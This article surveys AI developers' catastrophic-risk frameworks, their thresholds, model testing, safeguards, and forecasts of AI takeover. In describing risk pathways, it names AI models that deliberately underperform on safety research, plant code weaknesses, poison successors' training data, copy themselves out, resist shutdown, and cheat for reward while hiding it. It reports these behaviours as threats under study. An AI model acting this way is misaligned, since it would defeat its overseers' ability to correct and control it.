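# Are worst-case AI scenarios realistic, and is human misuse the more pressing risk?

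## What AI risk frameworks are and what the disagreement is about

An AI risk framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe harms it tracks, the AI abilities that would make it act, and the safeguards it would then apply, such as filters on a model's answers or protection against theft of the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and at least eleven other developers have followed. These policies cover extreme harms, including engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer stop. Critics doubt that such events are realistic, and some add that people who use AI to watch, manipulate and control others are the more urgent problem.

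The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long social media post. Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people still at Anthropic publicly backed the warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in line with human intentions. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI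 systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

The warning drew blunt replies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the companies recruit a certain kind of employee, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. The Pentagon also rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock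 market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Coxon had denied in advance that the fear was a marketing stunt. A company about to sell shares may gain from seeming enormously powerful, but it may also lose when its own staff announce that they have no plan for controlling the product. Motive settles little either way, because the probability of a disaster does not depend on who profits from talking about it.

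Hubinger's follow-up post matters more, though fewer people quoted it. He rated the risk from current models as low and worried instead about superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to International Business Times, Anthropic's August assessment also rated the risk from its models as low, but with less confidence than before and with early signs of acceleration. So a reader who sees no route from today's chatbots to extinction does not yet disagree with Hubinger, because the disagreement is about what comes next and how soon.

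### What a framework does

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The publishers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The practice began voluntarily, and sixteen companies promised to adopt it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It is now partly a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

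Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that match the risk.

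The rule had its first real use in August 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra, a model then in development, might be at the Critical level. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

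In that sequence, OpenAI had to establish what the model could do, but nobody had to predict a catastrophic cyberattack. Developers lean towards caution even when judging capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because its staff could not rule it out, without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. A framework is therefore a plan of precautions, and a harm's inclusion in one is weak evidence that the harm is likely. The lack of any past case is also weak evidence that a precaution is foolish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* notes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

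Companies can also revise these plans fairly easily. Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, its plan has separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023.

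### The main terms

A worst-case scenario is a described chain of events that ends in catastrophic harm, which planners choose for its severity and not because they expect it. For example, the owners of a block of flats may imagine a scooter battery that ignites at three in the morning and fills the only staircase with smoke while the residents sleep. They fit alarms and fire doors even though a fire will probably never happen in that building.

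The scenario is based on a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and, for AI, what AI adds to it. For the flats, the cause is the battery and the route is the staircase. A capability threshold is like a building rule that requires a second staircase above a certain height. An inspector can apply the rule by measuring the building, without predicting whether there will be a fire.

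Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. Suppose the night-time fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100 people. Its expected harm is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. If falls on the stairs kill one resident every fifty years, their expected harm is 0.02 deaths a year, twice that of the fire. But if the surveyor has underestimated the chance of fire and it is really 1 in 1,000, the fire's expected harm rises to 0.1 deaths a year, and the fire becomes the worse hazard. Fire engineers can estimate that chance from long records. Nobody has such records for pandemics that someone creates with an AI model's help, and much of the dispute comes from this lack of data.

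Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The system need not be malicious. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable system with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories, because its goal includes no stopping point. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is causing harm.

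Harmful human use means people or states using AI against other people, lawfully or not. "Misuse" is narrower and covers only use that breaks a law or a provider's rules. If a government uses AI to track its critics under a law it wrote for that purpose, this isn't misuse in this sense, but the harm to the critics is the same.

These definitions show that the field does not divide cleanly between worst-case scenarios and human misuse. METR lists three threat models as the most common across company frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In the first two, the attacker is human. The Los Angeles Times also reports that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries. The frameworks mostly leave out human use that causes harm gradually. METR's summary of the threat models in the twelve policies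 lists manipulation only for Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, and surveillance for none.

### How large a catastrophic harm has to be

Frameworks and laws set their own thresholds for catastrophic harm, and these differ widely. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) gives no figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and expressly declines to adopt any legal definition. Its one yardstick, for novel chemical and biological weapons, is events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

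OpenAI defines "severe harm" using numerical thresholds. California's lawmakers set much lower thresholds, which OpenAI restates in the framework it wrote to comply with that law and with European rules.

| Document | Term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (Anthropic) | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Harms such as existential threats or destabilised global systems |
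| Preparedness Framework, version 2 (OpenAI) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| California's SB 53, as restated by OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident, to which the model materially contributes |

A warning from the September dispute shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of infected machines and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that the idea was far-fetched. Such an attack would meet California's threshold on financial damage alone. It would fall well short of OpenAI's, by a factor of around a hundred if the damage were only a few billion dollars.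 Whether it met Anthropic's would depend on whether someone judged that it had fundamentally destabilised global systems.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether "catastrophic AI scenarios" are realistic because one has human extinction in mind and the other a disaster that kills as many people as an airliner crash. There may be good evidence for the smaller event but little for the larger one. California's condition of a single incident would also make it hard to include a surveillance programme that imprisons people a few at a time over years, however many it eventually harmed.

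### Three questions and four positions

Hubinger and Guerrero-Saade disagree about how probable the scenarios are, and the available estimates do little to settle the question. Nolan's article cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that such estimates are rough. A columnist went further in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, objecting that the researchers had no framework for assigning probabilities, but also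 thought it a mistake to laugh off the warnings.

Probability is only one input in deciding which harms deserve priority. Someone may think extinction very unlikely and still put it first because of its scale. Someone else may accept Hubinger's 10 percent and still want most of the money spent on present abuses, arguing that people know how to reduce those but not how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, which is an argument about priority.

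Another disagreement is whether attention to one harm reduces attention to another. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks it does. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks and is already doing harm, but argues that constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made matters worse. This is a claim about how budgets, news coverage and legislators' time are divided, and it could be false even if the end-of-the-world scenarios are unrealistic. Anthropic states that its policy is only one part of its approach to safety, and that its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society deal with other concerns. This leaves room for both kinds of work, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many people or how much money each gets. Some safeguards address both kinds of harm. In September Anthropic reported blocking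 attempts to use its models for surveillance, as well as for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Four positions recur in this debate. Some people hold that developers and governments should prepare for the worst case first, because no one could repair a loss that large. Sceptics hold that the scenarios are too improbable, or too vague about how one step leads to the next, to guide policy. Others hold that harmful human use is more pressing because it is already happening and has identifiable victims. Still others consider the concentration of power, in which a small group gains control of a society and normal checks can no longer reverse it, a catastrophic risk in itself. This last position has support inside the industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two disastrous outcomes in a post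 on September 14, one in which AI takes control of the future away from people and another in which one person or company ends up holding the power.

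## How developers build a catastrophic scenario

Developers build catastrophic scenarios in broadly similar ways. They choose an outcome and trace the pathways to it, meaning the specific routes from a first event to the final harm. They work out what AI would add to each pathway and set a capability threshold where that addition becomes dangerous. Then they test each model, add safeguards if it is or may be over the threshold, and rate the remaining risk. Someone who calls a scenario unrealistic may be disputing any one of these steps, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

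### Choosing the outcomes

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* sets out the company's criteria for prioritising threat models. It was the first of the assessments that Anthropic's policy now requires every three to six months. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five criteria, and a risk must meet all of them to get the company's closest monitoring.

| Subject of the criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
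|---|---|---|
| Size and likelihood | High potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage | Severe: a plausible threat model ends in severe harm. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway that frontier AI enables |
| What AI adds | A clear role for AI beyond other technologies and background conditions | Net new: nobody could do it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
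| History | The scenario survives comparison with past cases. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging rank lower, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern | None |
| Testing | None | Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm |
| Warning and repair | Threats with few early warning signs rank higher, as do those whose solution would help with other threats | Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists |

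Anthropic considers how likely a scenario is from the start, though it admits that it only sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and otherwise reasons informally. OpenAI requires only that someone can describe a chain of causes leading to the harm. That is a much lower bar, since people can describe how something might happen without thinking it likely.

OpenAI's measurability criterion excludes dangers that nobody can yet test for from the closest monitoring, however severe they are. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement because it saw a plausible, new and possibly irremediable risk. It put autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, on a list for further research because its threat model for that danger was not mature enough. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the same list. The revision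 also dropped persuasion from the tracked categories.

The requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy has a larger effect on the dispute about human misuse. Like California's single-incident condition, it tends to exclude slow harms such as a surveillance programme, in this case because a later government or court could in principle reverse them.

The resulting lists overlap only partly. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's February list covered known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, and automated research that speeds up whole technical fields, but not cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, commenting on the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd but understood the argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough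 on its own. A separate OpenAI framework for meeting legal duties adds harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The company estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation.

OpenAI says it drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its five criteria. Meta first defines a catastrophic outcome, then describes scenarios that could produce it, and only then works out which abilities a model would need. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from paths to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in one.

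### Tracing the pathways

Anthropic's analysis of sabotage is the fullest example of a threat model broken into pathways. In the February edition, Anthropic listed eight ways a model might cause harm, such as deliberately underperforming on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use, poisoning the data that trains its successors, copying itself outside the company, or distorting decisions inside a government.

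Most of these routes make a later disaster more likely rather than causing one themselves, and Anthropic estimates their harm from that increase in risk. For example, if the chance of some global catastrophe is 2 percent and sabotage by AI would raise it to 3 percent, the sabotage has half the expected harm of the original risk. By this reckoning, an event that itself kills nobody can rank close to the worst dangers on the list.

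Each extra step a pathway requires makes it less likely to be completed. If a pathway has five steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing it is about 3 percent. Having more pathways raises the chance that at least one is completed. With eight independent pathways at 3 percent each, that chance is more than one in five. These numbers are invented, but this is why two careful people can look at the same threat model and reach opposite impressions, depending on whether they focus on how much has to go wrong in each pathway or on how many pathways there are.

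However, nobody can list every route to catastrophe, so a list offers limited reassurance. The misalignment argument in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi finds the report's eight pathways plausible but rejects that claim. A company that has prepared for eight dangers it foresaw has learned little about how it would handle one it missed. thezvi also objects that the August threat model leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, which can do the same damage. In February, Anthropic had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

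### Deciding what AI adds and where to draw the line

A model that only repeats what a good library holds adds little danger, so developers measure how much a model adds to a baseline. For weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if developers compared each model with its predecessor, every release would look like a small step, and many small steps could pass a dangerous point without anyone noticing.

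OpenAI and Anthropic both consider a scenario in which a novice seeks a known biological weapon. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it gives anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help with creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's equivalent covers help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to create weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Experts already know how to make such weapons, and the worry is that AI would make that expertise available to many more people, some of whom want to use it.

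Some thresholds include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold.

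Other thresholds are defined only in words, so a change of wording can change whether a model crosses them. In February, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers obtain weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May 2026, the company revised the definition to track the threat more closely, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

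A model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The required level of damage fell at the same time, from far greater than that of COVID-19 to comparable or greater.

The new wording soon mattered. By June, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, meaning they would do significantly better with the model than with other tools. It also concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Someone applying the February wording could fairly have decided the other way. The blogger thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally and expects companies to adjust them when a crossing looks harmless. He would rather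 companies honour them even then, because an advance commitment has little value if the company can reinterpret it under pressure. In its defence, Anthropic promises in its policy that protections for novel weapons will be at least as strong as those for known ones and cover a wider range of uses.

### Testing the model on the novice scenario

Developers test models with safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who got around them. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts try to draw out dangerous help, ran automated tests, and held trials in which people attempted tasks with and without the model. The trials with people come closest to the scenario because they measure what a person gains from the model.

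Anthropic ran a planning trial with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants planned how they would obtain a biological weapon. The control group, which worked without the model, scored 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70 percent in this trial. Every participant made critical errors.

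The measured uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway. A trial cannot measure uplift precisely enough for such a small gap to show that a model is safe, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous and chose to act as if it was. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had also publicly promised not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it would have broken that promise if it had wrongly judged the model safe.

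A developer can reasonably act on a danger that it thinks improbable, because missing safeguards could contribute to deaths, while unneeded ones block some legitimate biology questions and cost money to run. OpenAI is similarly cautious when it interprets test results, treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

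The precaution has since become a working assumption. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several models as able to help people who have basic training obtain known weapons. It is still unclear whether newer models can stand in for experts.

### Adding safeguards

Anthropic calls the stronger package ASL-3. Its main part is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. The package also includes checks on users who receive exemptions, payments to outsiders who report ways of defeating the filters, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic says it does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that hold the models.

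The novice scenario depends on these safeguards working, and for eleven months some of them did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the August edition, reports that the classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found a job with one of its vendors.

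Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the others and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown failures exist, which affects how much confidence its ratings deserve.

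Filter testing has since improved. In October 2026 Anthropic declared in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an automated system that finds ways around its biological filters at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. Better testing would not have caught this failure, though, because the filter was not running.

Anthropic has also taken precautions that no fixed rule required. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its binding promise to pause but kept the option to do so.

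### Rating what remains

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment expresses the remaining risk as a product of three quantities:

risk = probability that the harmful behaviour occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The same arithmetic applies to the novice. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, and safeguards would prevent nine-tenths of the harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1, or one death. Without the safeguards, it is ten. thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it.

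Anthropic gives its summary ratings in words, without probabilities. The table compares the February and August ratings, as given by The Next Web and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less conviction |
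| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, with February's rating also corrected to low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

ai.rud.is describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, although February's table has it at very low. Anthropic has slipped over the same words. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its documentation for Claude Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as low where the detailed section had very low. Such mix-ups happen easily when no number separates one label from the next. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and for a harm on the scale of a pandemic the difference is enormous.

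The labels also combine the size of the risk with the raters' confidence in their assessment. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It added that its arguments, which rest partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly, probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change. The disagreement became public because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the draft for omissions. According to the review, the section was largely faithful, but one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

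### Marginal and absolute risk

Each rating in the February edition covers two risks. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models with equally weak filters, and together they create a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster. If one developer withdraws, most attackers switch to another model, and the chance might fall only to 0.99 percent. That developer's marginal risk is then 0.01 percentage points. Each of the ten can truthfully call its own contribution tiny while the absolute risk stays at 1 percent.

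Anthropic uses this problem to justify its weaker promises, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the poorest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning could excuse almost anything, but the policy partly limits its use. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies heavily on its small marginal share of that risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

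Neither measure fully captures the effect of one developer on the others. Anthropic concedes that its models may speed up rivals who copy them, attract investment to the field, or show what is possible, and that those rivals may have weaker safeguards. It calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings but does not estimate how large the effect is.

### What the procedure can establish about likelihood

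The planning trial measured one stage of one pathway. A score 2.53 times higher on a written plan would mean 2.53 times as many successful attacks only if planning were the only obstacle. An attacker must also obtain materials, do skilled work by hand and avoid the police. The trial measured none of this, nor how many people want to make such a weapon.

Past attacks are the usual guide to attackers' intentions, and Anthropic's criteria give lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare. The criteria make an exception where there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Novices have hardly ever carried out mass-casualty biological attacks, so that scenario stays on the list only because tests of uplift supply such reasons. A sceptic can accept every test result and still reply that these attacks have been rare for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, perhaps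 a lack of motive.

The contractor episode offers a little evidence about motive. When nobody in a large sample does something, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about three divided by the sample size. For a sample of 50,000, that is roughly one person in 17,000, which would still allow for some 6,000 people among 100 million users. The sample is also a poor one, since people hired to rate chatbot answers differ from the public, and a careful attacker might avoid typing a plan into an employer's system. The evidence is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a worrying number of would-be attackers.

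Outside reviewers have mostly criticised the reasoning behind the ratings without proposing higher ones. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. It had significant objections to the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of results. METR's updated review adds that the argument overlooked how AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This criticism challenges a central part of Anthropic's case, which relied on its model being far from full automation.

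A risk estimate of "very low" can be correct even if it is poorly supported. A heading in thezvi's later commentary, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the Risk Report's method while affirming that risk is low. Outsiders who know the systems well can agree with a conclusion but distrust the method behind it. Weaknesses in a company's argument are therefore not by themselves evidence for or against the scenario.

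Reviewers also worry about who assesses the risks. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for novel weapons, run more trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic's best automated tests of research ability no longer detect improvements, and in February the company admitted that concluding a model had not crossed a threshold in this area required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its policy requires full external review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026 but had not done so for the August edition.

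## The case for preparing for the worst case first

Someone who accepts Anthropic's "low" ratings can still believe that the worst case deserves attention first. On this view, a catastrophe will probably not happen, but people must act in advance to prevent it because it would be enormous and permanent and might come with little notice. Developers reason this way when they explain their own frameworks. Others give the worst case the same priority because they expect a catastrophe if AI development continues as it is, and they think the frameworks understate the danger. Developers offer thresholds and safeguards while they keep building, but many of those who expect a catastrophe want them to slow down or stop.

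### Why permanence matters as well as size

A small chance of a huge loss can outweigh a likely small one, but much of the argument for preparing for the worst case first depends on whether anyone could undo the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, grades loss-of-control scenarios on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. An AI agent that wipes a hospital's records does severe damage, but staff can disconnect it and restore a backup. An agent that has copied itself to thousands of machines might do less damage on its first day but far more over a year, because nobody can find every copy.

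*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI with cars. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, but gives only its authors' views. Manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt existed, and many people died in the meantime. No crash could end civilisation, so engineers had time to study the deaths and lawmakers to respond, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

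People who hold this view compare most present AI harms to car crashes, which societies can learn from. A bank can refund a customer whom a criminal deceived with a cloned voice. A court can free someone arrested because face-recognition software misidentified them, and a legislature can then restrict the software. These corrections can come too late for victims, as seat belts did for people who had already died. The argument also assumes that the courts, legislatures and newspapers that expose and correct abuses will keep working, which people who worry about surveillance states do not take for granted.

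### Whether there would be a warning

Filters take months to build and test, and laws take longer. If AI went suddenly from harmless to catastrophic, any response that began afterwards would come too late. When the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026, it praised him for taking seriously the idea that developers have to be ready before their systems become more dangerous. The dangerous point would also be hard to recognise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that as AI surpasses people in more and more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

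Events in 2026 have weakened the fear of a sudden jump. A writer who shared it argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the past year had disproved it, because AI agents had caused several alarming but limited incidents and both companies and governments had paid attention. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic began the September dispute, also called such incidents "warning shots" and said they made agreements among American AI companies more realistic, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

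A warning helps only if there is enough time to act on it. Christiano said in October that the incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms", but that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The time between the small harms and the irreversible ones depends on how fast AI improves, which is why people who fear a catastrophe put so much effort into forecasting its pace.

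### Why a quiet record does not reassure them

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent a year, three years would pass without one about 86 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent if the chance were 0.1 percent a year. That difference is small, so someone who began unsure which annual risk was right should remain almost as unsure after three years without a catastrophe.

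That calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant. Christiano and Hubinger expect it to come mainly from systems that do not exist yet, so they can learn little from the record of weaker systems. A safeguard can also fail during a quiet period without anyone noticing. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, had quiet months while their biological filters were off. More generally, Collman and colleagues write that if AI accidents stay limited for a few more years, society will have been lucky, and the developers' risk management will deserve little of the credit.

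If the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against a high estimate of the risk, it doesn't support one either. People who argue this way therefore need other evidence, and they point to how quickly AI is improving and to what its training rewards.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

People in the field often give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear war. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society,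 so the numbers can't be directly compared or averaged. Amodei's estimate is also much higher than the "low" risk rating in Anthropic's reports, which cover only the company's present models.

Three warnings from the autumn of 2026 have had the most influence. Christiano gave one in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and the podcast 80,000 Hours published his talk as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Hubinger gave another in the September post about human extinction. The third was published on November 10 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will take over AI research.

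| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4 percent; 15 percent |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk", with no figure |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10 percent |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | During 2027 | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
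| AI Futures Project, November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent, without a deliberate slowdown |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including a president, would be as helpless as one person facing the United States military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but considers a takeover terrible even if everyone survives, because people would lose the power to govern themselves. Takeover is a broader event than the extinction Hubinger described, and Christiano considers a much shorter period.

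News reports also quoted Christiano as comparing the odds to a coin flip. That comparison assumed companies would build AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano hopes they won't, and that the real chance is therefore much lower. Christiano told the audience that any number is somebody's opinion, because there is no model or set of comparable past events to calculate one from.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026) gives the reasons. AI may soon do all the work of AI research. Those systems would then build better ones, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. An agent that learns to want reward, or something that usually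 goes with it, may have reason to cheat, gather resources and hide what it has done. A fault of this kind that is small in today's agents would matter far more in a system that could outmanoeuvre its overseers.

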